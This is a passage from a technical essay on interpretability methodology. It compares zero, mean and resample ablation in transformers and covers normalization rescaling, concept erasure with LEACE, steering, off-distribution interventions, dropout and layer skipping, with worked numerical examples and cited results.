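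The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. With normalization running as usual, the AUC was 0.941, so on average about eight of the 133 other heads ranked above a given backup head. Freezing the scale raised the AUC to 0.983, which reduced that number to about two. Freezing LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean as well gave an AUC of 0.978.

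The backup heads kept 81% of their growth when the scale was frozen, so rescaling had not created it. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to clearly below zero, because freezing the scale removed a rescaling effect that had made these unrelated heads look more like backups.

Ablating with means instead of zeros, with normalization running as usual, raised the AUC to 0.974, which gave most of the improvement that freezing normalization did. This fits with zeros having distorted the scale, but means also preserve constants that later layers use, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

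Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller role for normalization in their true-or-false task. They examined three later neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, whose contribution to the verdict changed when the researchers altered the main neurons. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change. It also can't explain why all three neurons switched between opposing and supporting the verdict when the intervention was strong enough, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number changes its size but not its sign.

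This result does not contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because the interventions differed. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the activation from the opposite statement, or pushed the activation further in that direction. Such a swap does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, and at the ordinary strength the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.08. Ahmad and colleagues do not extend their result to experiments that delete a component, and they recommend keeping the frozen scale as a control in those experiments.

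### A constant as a reference length

Rescaling can do a different kind of harm if, as ojorgensen conjectures, a large common mean lets a model distinguish weak features from strong ones. For example, suppose the common mean is (10, 0) and the second axis represents a feature with strength 0.5 in one text and 5 in another. For simplicity, the normalization in this example scales every vector to length 1.

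| | Feature at 0.5 | Feature at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream with the mean | (10, 0.5) | (10, 5) |
| Feature after normalization | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Stream with the mean set to zero | (0, 0.5) | (0, 5) |
| Feature after normalization | 1 | 1 |

With the mean in place, the normalized feature is about nine times as large in the second text as in the first. When the mean is zeroed, the next layer's input is the same for both texts. The mean carries no information about either text because it is identical for both, but zeroing it makes information from another component unreadable. Zeroing also makes the weak feature appear twenty times as strong as before. Mean ablation would avoid both problems because it leaves the mean in place.

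A real stream contains many other vectors that can also serve as a reference. If both texts also had a value of 3 on a third axis, the feature would normalize to 0.16 and 0.86 after the mean was zeroed. The strong feature would still be about five times as large as the weak one, so zeroing the mean would compress differences in strength without erasing them.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader idea that models use large constants to control the scale. It describes dimensions of the residual stream that are large for almost every token in current models such as Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The learned gain of RMSNorm is often tiny in these dimensions. In one case it is 0.006, while the average is about 1. RMSNorm applies the gain after dividing by $S$, so a large value in one of these dimensions counts fully towards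 $S$ and then nearly disappears. Its main effect is to make all the other entries smaller.

Qiu and colleagues then altered these values while training models with two billion parameters. In a standard model, capping every entry of the stream at 100 made training fail. In a model with few massive activations, a cap of 10 raised the final loss by 0.003. When they instead gave that model a learned gate after each normalization, as another way to rescale its inputs, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell by 0.006. This is good evidence that the constants serve partly to rescale. It doesn't show that models use them to encode the strength of features, and capping values throughout training differs from zeroing them in a finished model.

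A component that writes mainly into a dimension with a tiny normalization gain may pass almost nothing to later layers directly. Zeroing it can still do a lot of damage, because normalization then scales up everything else in the stream.

### Zeroing the whole stream

The limiting case is to zero the entire residual stream. LayerNorm then subtracts a mean of zero, divides by the square root of its tiny constant $\epsilon$, which still gives zero, and adds its learned bias $b$. The next layer in a model such as GPT-2 therefore computes its output from $b$, a fixed vector that is generally not zero.

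RMSNorm has no bias, so it returns zero when its input is zero. If a researcher zeroes the residual stream at every position of a Llama model with no biases, each later attention head averages value vectors that are all zero, and each later MLP outputs zero. The stream stays at zero, all logits are zero, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which is perhaps the closest zero comes to meaning "no evidence" in a transformer.

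Zeroing the stream at a single position has a different result even in that model. The query there is zero, so every head in the next attention layer gives equal weight to that position and all earlier ones. The heads then write an average of the earlier tokens' values into the empty stream, and the model continues from this blend of the preceding text.

Nor is zero the natural end of a gradual reduction. Suppose the stream has a root mean square of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. If the researcher multiplies the stream by 0.01, RMSNorm scales it back up to 95% of its usual size, and the next layer hardly notices. Multiplying by 0.001 leaves 30%, and multiplying by zero leaves nothing. Almost the whole effect on that layer's input comes from removing the last 1% of the stream. (Layers further on can still respond to the milder reduction, because the next layer's output is now much larger than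 the stream it joins.)

### Models that also normalize outputs

Some transformers normalize twice, once when a layer reads the residual stream and again before the layer's output is added back to it. Gemma 2 and the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both do this. Zeroing one head in such a model also changes what the other heads in the same layer add to the stream.

Suppose two heads produce (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the output normalization scales their sum, (3, 4), to length 1. The layer then adds (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream. If a researcher zeroes the second head, the sum is (3, 0) and the layer adds (1, 0), so the first head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1 before it reaches any later layer. Zeroing a neuron in an MLP rescales the other neurons' contributions in the same way. Zeroing the layer's whole output after the output normalization avoids the problem, since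 no part of the layer remains to be scaled up.

Output normalization can also limit how much one layer matters to the size of the stream. If $n$ layers have each added a vector of the same length, in unrelated directions, the stream's length is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Zeroing one layer's output then scales up the others by

$$\frac{S}{S'} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}} .$$

The ratio is 1.41 when two layers have written to the stream and 1.008 when sixty have. Under these assumptions, the distortion is greatest for the layers that read the stream soon after the zero and has almost disappeared by the end of a deep model.

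## Setting a direction to zero

To find out whether a model uses a concept such as sentiment or part of speech, researchers often ablate a direction instead of a head or a neuron. This sets the residual stream's coordinate along that direction to zero. That coordinate can include a large constant that many components have contributed to.

### Two ways to remove a direction

For a direction $u$ of length one, the stream's coordinate is $u \cdot x$, and the usual edit subtracts the part of the stream that lies along $u$:

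$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u .$$

The new coordinate along $u$ is zero, and everything at right angles to $u$ stays as it was. The alternative is to set the coordinate to its average. If $\bar x$ is the mean of the stream over a reference distribution and $P = uu^\top$ is the matrix that projects onto $u$, the edit is

$$x' = x + P(\bar x - x) = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot \bar x)\,u .$$

The two results differ by $(u \cdot \bar x)\,u$, a vector that is the same for every input.

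Suppose the coordinate is 48 for present-tense sentences and 52 for past-tense sentences, and the two are equally common. Zero ablation sets it to 0 for every sentence, and mean ablation sets it to 50. Both remove the difference of 4 between the tenses, but zero ablation moves each activation by about 50, while mean ablation moves it by only 2. The average squared change is 2,504 for zero ablation and 4 for mean ablation, so more than 99.8% of the squared change from zero ablation is unrelated to tense.

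As in the true-or-false example, zero favours one answer. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zero is on the same side of the midpoint as the present-tense value, but 25 times as far from the midpoint.

### When a constant makes a direction look important

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) warns that zeroing a direction can exaggerate its importance if a classifier or a later layer relies on the coordinate along it as an implicit bias term. The loss would then rise sharply, even though replacing the coordinate with a typical constant would have raised it only slightly.

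To see how this could happen, suppose a classifier in the same model decides whether a word is a noun. Other directions supply evidence $e$, which is 3 for nouns and −3 for other words, and the classifier answers "noun" when the score

$$e + 0.1\,(u \cdot x) - 5$$

is positive.

| Coordinate along $u$ | Score for nouns | Score for other words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 48 or 52 | 2.8 or 3.2 | −3.2 or −2.8 | 100% |
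| Set to the mean, 50 | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| Set to zero | −2 | −8 | 50% |

(The last figure assumes half the words are nouns.) The direction carries no information about nouns, but zeroing it reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Belrose and colleagues presented this as a possibility rather than a measured result. Because of it, they used mean ablation when searching for the directions that most affect a model's predictions.

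The same concern shaped the tuned lens, a tool for reading a provisional prediction from a middle layer. Its predecessor, nostalgebraist's logit lens, applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at that layer, which amounts to zeroing the outputs of all later layers. Belrose and colleagues called that choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary".

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured how far the logit lens's average token probabilities were from the model's own. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. The tuned lens, which adds a learned constant and matrix, greatly reduced the divergence. Because it adds both, the improvement does not show how much of the divergence the missing constant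 caused.

Zeroing did less harm in another of their experiments, which zeroed the output of one layer of Pythia 6.9B at a time. The loss barely rose for any layer except the first. Removing a single constant can therefore be harmless even if removing many together is not.

### What it takes to erase a concept

*LEACE* (2023), another paper led by Belrose, shows that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every class.

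One half of the proof is short. Let $Z$ be the class, and let a classifier compute $Wx + k$. For a convex loss $\mathcal{L}$, such as the usual cross-entropy, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing each activation with the mean of its class cannot increase the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(Wx + k,\, Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid Z] + k,\, Z\big) .$$

If all class means equal $\bar x$, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that outputs $W\bar x + k$ for every input. The original classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess. According to a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, neutralizing the direction from one class mean to the other is both necessary and sufficient for a concept with two classes. In the tense example, that direction is $u$.

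Setting the coordinate to 0, 50 or −1,000 would meet the condition, because the class means have to coincide but can do so at any value. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that sending every activation to the zero vector hides any concept. This is useless in practice because it also destroys everything else the activations represent. Showing that an edit erased a concept therefore does not justify the replacement value.

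### The least disruptive eraser

*LEACE* therefore adds a second requirement, that the edit should change the activations as little as possible. It considers affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix $A$ and add a fixed offset $b$. Let $c = A\bar x + b - \bar x$ be the distance and direction in which the map moves the mean. The expected squared change is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|Ax + b - x|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|(A - I)(x - \bar x)|^2 + |c|^2 ,$$

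which separates variation from constant as before. Whether the map erases the concept depends only on $A$, because adding the same offset to every activation cannot make different class means equal. The offset is free to make $c$ zero, which requires

$$b = \bar x - A\bar x .$$

The least disruptive eraser therefore preserves the mean. A projection without an offset does this only if the mean is already zero along the removed direction. In the tense example, the projection shifts the mean, and $|c|^2$ accounts for 2,500 of the total 2,504.

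An edit that preserves the mean can still change activations more than necessary. *LEACE* gives an example with two coordinates and a concept $Z$ that is −1 or 1. The first coordinate is also −1 or 1, independently of $Z$, and the second is the sum of the first and $Z$. The second coordinate has a mean of zero, so zero and mean ablation both set it to 0, with an average squared change of 2. The *LEACE* eraser instead sets the second coordinate equal to the first. This also removes all information about $Z$, but the average squared change is only 1 because the edit keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

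The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is always 50 for one class and is equally likely to be 48 or 52 for the other. The means are equal, so the LEACE eraser changes nothing, but a few neurons could still distinguish the classes. Mean ablation would remove this difference by setting the coordinate to 50 in every example.

In experiments on language models, *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer. The comparison method, SAL, removes the same linear information but has no offset and does not account for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The control is a random erasure of the same number of dimensions.

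| Model | Intact | Random | *LEACE* | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. A researcher who used only SAL would have attributed more than twice as much damage to the loss of parts of speech as one who used LEACE. Some of the difference may come from the missing offset, but it could also arise because SAL doesn't account for correlations.

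The Pythia 12B result shows that an edit can do harm even when it preserves the mean. Even with *LEACE*, the model did worse than a predictor that ignores the context and uses only token frequencies, which lost information alone cannot explain.

### How far the stream is from the origin

The constant of 50 and variation of 2 are invented, but large offsets are common in some real models. In GPT-2 XL, ojorgensen found an offset so large that the averages for three story genres shared seven of their top eight tokens.

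Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues measured the offset in more models in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They took the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which is close to zero when activations point evenly in all directions from the origin. For vectors of equal length, this average is the share of their squared length that comes from the mean. The residual stream had an offset at every layer of the GPT-2 models, though it was small in the earliest layers of the two largest. The offset was substantial in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much smaller but not zero in Llama 2.

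Subtracting the mean also helped in practice. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activations on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the stream to make the model perform that task. At layer 15, accuracy across six tasks averaged 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% when they first subtracted the general mean from it. Subtraction did not help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset did not seem to predict how much subtraction helped.

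An offset in the whole stream affects a particular direction only to the extent that the direction points along the mean. If $\theta$ is the angle between them,

$$u \cdot \bar x = |\bar x| \cos\theta .$$

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the mean activation is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. If the mean has length 50, the average coordinate along such a direction is only about 0.8 in magnitude, so setting it to zero removes little of the mean.

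Researchers do not choose directions at random, however, and some methods tend to pick a direction close to the mean. In a late layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Cao and colleagues found a cosine of nearly 0.99 between the mean and the top singular direction, the one that accounts for the most squared length in the activations. A researcher who looks for the most prominent direction without first subtracting the mean may therefore mostly recover the mean.

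Using the difference between two class means avoids this problem, but zeroing still removes the common mean's component along the direction. The subtraction cancels the common mean, but the activations still contain it. In the tense example, the difference is $4u$, which does not include the 50, but zeroing the coordinate along $u$ removes all of the 50.

### Random directions as a control

Studies often remove random directions as well as the chosen one to show that the damage is specific to a concept. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) projected an axis from negative to positive emotion out of the activations of three language models, then used a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from those activations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 37 percentage points, compared with at most 0.88 points for random directions of the same length.

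This control shows that removing a random direction does less harm, but it doesn't test whether the missing constant contributed to the drop, because a random direction usually contains very little of the mean. The classifier had learned from intact activations, so a constant shift along the emotion axis could push many reviews across its threshold, as in the noun example. Setting the coordinate to its mean would show how much of the drop came from losing the distinction between positive and negative reviews.

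*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compares removing an emotion subspace (a set of several directions) with removing a random subspace whose removal changes the activations by the same amount, and counts only the accuracy lost beyond what the random removal causes. This controls for the size of the change but, as the paper acknowledges, not for its direction or its effects on later layers. A model may rely on the constant along the emotion directions but not on an equally large part of the residual stream elsewhere.

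### Reversing a concept instead of erasing it

The choice of reference point matters even more when researchers reverse or exaggerate a concept. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that plain projection to zero is the least disruptive affine eraser if the activations have a mean of zero, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Otherwise, the best edit generally needs an offset and must account for correlations.

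A strength $\beta$ controls how far these edits go: 1 erases the concept, 2 reverses it, and larger values exaggerate the reversal. Plain steering multiplies the whole coordinate by $1 - \beta$, while the mean-preserving version multiplies only its distance from the mean. In the tense example, where all the variation related to tense lies along $u$, this gives:

| Strength | Plain: 48 and 52 become | Mean-preserving: 48 and 52 become |
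|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 2 | −48 and −52 | 52 and 48 |
| 5 | −192 and −208 | 58 and 42 |

At strength 2, the mean-preserving edit exactly swaps the two tenses' values, while the plain edit moves both to values the model never produces.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested such edits on Llama-2-7B-chat by trying to turn toxicity into helpfulness. They also scored, from 0 to 10, how well the model still expressed four unrelated concepts, including politeness and mathematics. The intact model scored 8.46. At strength 3, plain steering scored 8.45 and a version of *LEACE* adapted to reversing concepts scored 8.47. At strength 5, plain steering fell to 3.11, while the adapted *LEACE* still scored 8.47. Multiplying a constant would have this effect, but the methods also differ in how they treat correlations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the constant.

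### When the origin is a fair reference

Zero is a reasonable replacement when inputs that lack the feature already have coordinates near zero. Suppose the coordinate along a direction is about 0 on English text and 8 on French text. Setting it to zero on French text gives it the value it normally has on English text. The mean can be a worse choice. If half the reference texts are French, the mean is about 4, which occurs in neither language.

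However, a coordinate's value when a feature is absent can differ from its value when the model is undecided between two answers. Suppose a coordinate is 0 on ordinary text, 3 on true statements and 5 on false ones. Zero is then typical of text that makes no such statement, but it is 4 away from the midpoint between true and false, while the values for true and false statements are each 1 away. Resampling from ordinary text doesn't solve this. Ahmad and colleagues show that when a unit's average on such text is near zero, resampling shifts the unit by the same average amount as zero ablation, with added noise.

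All these edits have the form

$$x' = x - \big(u \cdot (x - r)\big)\,u$$

for some reference point $r$. Plain projection uses the origin, and mean ablation uses $\bar x$. To make an input look as if it lacked the feature, $r$ should be the average activation on inputs without it. If that average has a coordinate near zero along $u$, the origin gives nearly the same result. A researcher can check this before the experiment by running the intact model on such inputs and looking at how their coordinates are distributed.

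## When zero is a value the model has seen

Many neurons output exactly zero on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for them. The common objection that zero ablation takes the model off-distribution is therefore weaker for such components. The objection should also specify what "off-distribution" means, because a value can be off-distribution in more than one way.

### Rare, clashing and impossible values

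Suppose a researcher overwrites a component's output with $a$ while the other activations that later layers read have the values $r$. The combination can be off-distribution to three degrees:

- Rare: the component hardly ever writes a value near $a$, so $P(A(X) \approx a)$ is small over the reference distribution.
- Clashing: the component often writes values near $a$, but not alongside these other activations, so $P(A(X) \approx a \mid R(X) \approx r)$ is small.
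- Impossible: no text at all, inside or outside the reference distribution, produces $a$ and $r$ together.

Zero can fall under any of these headings, or none.

| What the component normally writes | Effect of writing zero |
|---|---|
| Always between 4 and 6 | Rare |
| 0 in English text and 8 in French, like a second component that detects French from other words | On English text, no change. On French text, clashing, though an English quotation in a French article might produce it |
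| Always exactly twice what an earlier component writes, which is now 4 | Impossible |

The definitions use "≈" because they are useful only with some tolerance for small differences. A model reads a finite number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it can produce only a finite set of activation vectors. If the definitions required exact equality, almost any replacement value, including the mean, would give a combination the model can't produce.

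In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) classify an altered representation as divergent if it lies outside the set that real inputs of the intended class produce. They also prove that an intervention can produce a divergent representation even when every number in it comes from a real input. Suppose the representations of a class fill a disk of radius $r$ centred at the origin, and two real inputs lie at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disk, at a distance of $1.41r$ from the centre. With enough attempts, such recombination produces a point outside nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Resample ablation therefore avoids rare values but can still produce clashing or impossible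 combinations.

### Why training doesn't settle what happens there

Training adjusts a model's weights only in response to activations that the training texts produce. Two models that agree on all of those have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. A small circuit from Grant and colleagues shows what this can mean for a zero. It has four inputs and three ReLU neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
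$$n_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three neurons, and a positive score means class A. Real inputs take only four values. In all four, the input $h_3$ is 1, so it carries no information, and $n_3$ is 0.

| Real input | Class | Score, intact | Score with $h_3$ at its mean | Score with $h_3$ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
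| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing $h_3$ switches on $n_3$ for both class-A inputs. Every answer is still right, so a researcher who counts right answers would notice nothing. But for the first input, 80% of the score now comes from a neuron that no real input activates. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. (In their own example, a different intervention switches on $n_3$: they add the difference between the two class means to a class-B input.)

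The outcome could just as easily have been bad. $n_3$ is 0 on every real input, so the gradient for its output weight is also 0. If that weight were −10 instead of 1, the training loss would be the same, but zeroing $h_3$ would make the circuit misclassify both class-A inputs.

Real training provides some protection. Developers usually apply weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero whether or not the model uses them. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU language model with weight decay and found many dead neurons, whose input weights were less than a thousandth of the average size. An ablation is unlikely to activate such a neuron. Networks also tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so a slightly unusual value often has only a small effect. Neither point gives much reassurance when zero is far from any value the component writes.

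### Unfamiliar values can be harmless

An unfamiliar value does nothing if later layers ignore the difference. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh .$$

Grant and colleagues also describe a component whose effect depends only on the sign of its output. Changing that output from 7 to 3 may produce a combination that never occurs naturally, but the model computes the same result. Something similar may be true of the models that were almost unharmed when researchers zeroed their massive activations.

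However, a change that is harmless in one context can have side effects in another. Grant and colleagues extend their circuit with a third class, C, and a number that depends on the context. After their intervention, the circuit answers A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, the circuit never answers C when the number is between 0.75 and 1. Testing only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

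*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether an intervention's distance from the natural activations shows whether it is misleading. The study planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every prompt in the test set, so they don't affect the intact model's answers. Switching them off after an intervention reveals whether the answer depended on them. The interventions swapped or shifted activations and did not include zero ablation, but the same question applies to it.

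Liu and Chen took interventions that produced the expected answer and tested whether those that worked through a planted pathway were further from the nearest natural activation than the others. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so these misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations. On subject–verb agreement, the AUC never exceeded 0.62.

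A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges. When they instead spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Unnatural combinations are therefore much harder to detect than unusual individual values, and checking neurons one at a time is not enough.

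It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one kind of intervention on the agreement task. For that intervention, an optimiser searched for a direction that changed the answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry it. These figures exclude pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

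### Three objections from causal scrubbing

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example for each of its objections to zero and mean ablation. One objection is that these ablations take the model off distribution in an unprincipled way, which the appendix illustrates with a drawing of a module that writes two numbers. The module's outputs form a cloud of points that contains neither zero nor the mean.

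A ring makes the problem with the mean easier to see. Suppose a component's outputs always lie on a ring of radius 1, and the position around the ring represents the day of the week. If the outputs are spread evenly, their mean is the centre of the ring, which the component never writes. Whether zero is any better depends on where the ring is:

| Centre of the ring | Mean ablation writes | Zero ablation writes |
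|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | A point that never occurs, 1 away from every output | A point that never occurs, 4 to 6 away |
| (0, 0) | A point that never occurs, 1 away from every output | The same point |
| (1, 0) | A point that never occurs, 1 away from every output | A point on the ring |

In the last case, zero is an ordinary output, but it represents a particular day, so later layers would process every text as if it mentioned that day. The centre, which never occurs, might better represent an unknown day, or it might cause behaviour that training never tested.

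One objection is that fixing a module's output at its mean can affect performance unpredictably. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules doesn't matter on the test data, but fixing that module at its mean raises every prediction by 2. If the right answer is 10 and the model had predicted 12, its squared error rises from 4 to 16, and the module looks important. If the model had predicted 8, its squared error falls from 4 to 0, and the module looks harmful. Resampling avoids both wrong conclusions here, because swapping one of the module's real outputs for another makes no difference on this data.

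In the last example, a model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. The model normally relies on M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 as a backup and does almost as well. If a researcher zeroes M2, M3 takes over and M2 appears to do nothing. If the researcher instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input, M3 does not take over, and performance drops. *Causal scrubbing* concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

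Zero ablation gives a misleading result in this case because the model has seen zero before. The result correctly shows that the model can do well without M2, which is what Li and Janson's standard of best achievable performance would measure. But it would be wrong to conclude that the intact model doesn't use M2.

All three objections also apply to mean ablation. The ring and the regression model apply directly, and in the backup example M2's mean is zero, so zero and mean ablation insert the same value. Resampling has a related weakness. *Causal scrubbing* calls for replacement activations that keep some of their usual correlations, but leaves open "exactly which ones matter".

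### Neurons that are usually zero

Zero is a much more ordinary value for a ReLU neuron. In a network with random weights, about half of these neurons' outputs are exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported that the share is far higher in trained transformers, although different inputs activate different neurons and nearly all neurons are active on some input. In Lomeli and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, 94.8% of the neuron outputs were exactly zero.

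Suppose a ReLU neuron is 0 on 95% of tokens and 10 on the other 5%. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Zero ablation changes the neuron only on the 5% of tokens where it is active, while mean ablation changes it on every token and adds a weak activation where its feature is absent. Mean ablation still has a slightly smaller expected squared change (4.75 compared with 5), but most researchers would prefer to change only the tokens on which the neuron is active.

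Zero may still clash with the rest of the layer on those tokens. If twenty neurons respond to French and a researcher zeroes one of them, later layers receive nineteen signals that the text is French and one that it isn't. This is a much milder problem than giving the neuron a value it never outputs, but it remains even if the neuron outputs zero on most tokens.

The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate an activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions. The weights, called latents, are exactly zero for most directions on any given token. Setting a latent to zero therefore gives it the value it has when its feature is absent, and leaves the constant in place. A latent that is active on nearly every token is an exception, because it acts much like part of the constant. Grant and colleagues found that the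 approximations differ measurably from natural activations even before anyone ablates a latent.

Most current language models do not use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted MLP design is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. It computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them:

$$n = (W_{\text{up}}\,x) \odot \operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x), \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

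SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero. Lomeli and colleagues found that only 0.0002% of SiLU outputs were zero in the SiLU version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GELU behaves similarly.

But many activations in these models are close to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the smallest activations on each token could be zeroed before a model lost more than 1% of its performance. In the pretrained Gemma 3 models, this was 50% of MLP neurons with one billion parameters and 74% with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 52%.

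These results show that an activation being exactly zero does not in itself harm such models, but they do not show that zeroing a whole neuron is safe. Szatkowski and colleagues chose which small activations to zero separately for each token, so each zero was close to the value it replaced. Zeroing one neuron throughout a text also removes its large activations, which usually occur on the tokens of interest. There is even less reason to expect attention head outputs to be near zero, because no activation function pushes them there and each head's attention weights must sum to one.

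### Dropout

Dropout sets some activations to zero during training. *Causal scrubbing* says this makes zero ablation slightly more reasonable for models trained with dropout, but adds that it is rarely clear how a model handles dropout internally. The model might learn to treat a zero as missing information, or it might copy information into several neurons so that losing a few does little harm.

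An experiment by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, suggests that copying is at least part of the answer. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and then zeroed more and more neurons. Some networks were trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. These networks kept nearly all of their training accuracy until the share of zeroed neurons reached the dropout rate, then deteriorated much faster than networks trained on correct labels. We would expect this if training had encouraged just enough copies to withstand the usual amount of dropout.

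Most ablations also remove activations in a pattern that dropout almost never produces. If training drops each activation independently with 10% probability, the chance of dropping all 64 entries of an attention head at one position is $10^{-64}$. Dropout also normally scales up the remaining activations to compensate for the missing ones, at this rate by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, while ablation leaves them unscaled.

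Large language models mostly don't see zeros from dropout during training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that developers no longer use dropout for these models, because a model that reads its training data only once hardly overfits. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT and Pythia models with different amounts of dropout, the models trained without it performed best on language modelling, grammar, question answering and inference.

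### Skipping a whole layer

Zeroing everything a layer writes leaves the residual stream as it was before that layer. The next layer then reads a vector that the model produced for this text, but from one layer earlier than usual. The parts of that vector are consistent with each other, which is not generally true after a researcher zeroes one head and leaves the other heads running.

The more a skipped layer would have changed the stream, the less the next layer's input resembles what it received in training. The streams before and after a layer have a cosine similarity of 0.999 if the layer writes a vector 5% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, but only 0.32 if an early layer writes one three times as long as the stream, also at right angles. This fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that skipping any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely raised the loss. A layer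 that writes massive activations would be another exception, since every later layer was trained with them present.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to work with layers missing. Lomeli and colleagues describe LayerDrop, a 2019 method that randomly skips entire layers during training. Developers can later remove some layers from the trained model to make it faster.

### Image networks in which zero beat the mean

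Morcos and colleagues also compared replacement values in an 11-layer convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Such a network consists of feature maps, which are grids of neurons that detect the same pattern at every place in the image. The researchers ablated more and more maps, setting them either to zero or to their mean over the training images, and zero did significantly less damage. They used zero in all their other experiments.

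This is a counterexample to the idea that the mean is always the safer choice, but it may not carry over to transformers. The network used ReLU, so zero was probably the most common activation and the mean a rare one. The researchers also averaged each position in a map separately. Averaging over thousands of different images this way produces a faint blur across the whole map, whereas a real map typically has strong activations in a few places and zeros elsewhere.

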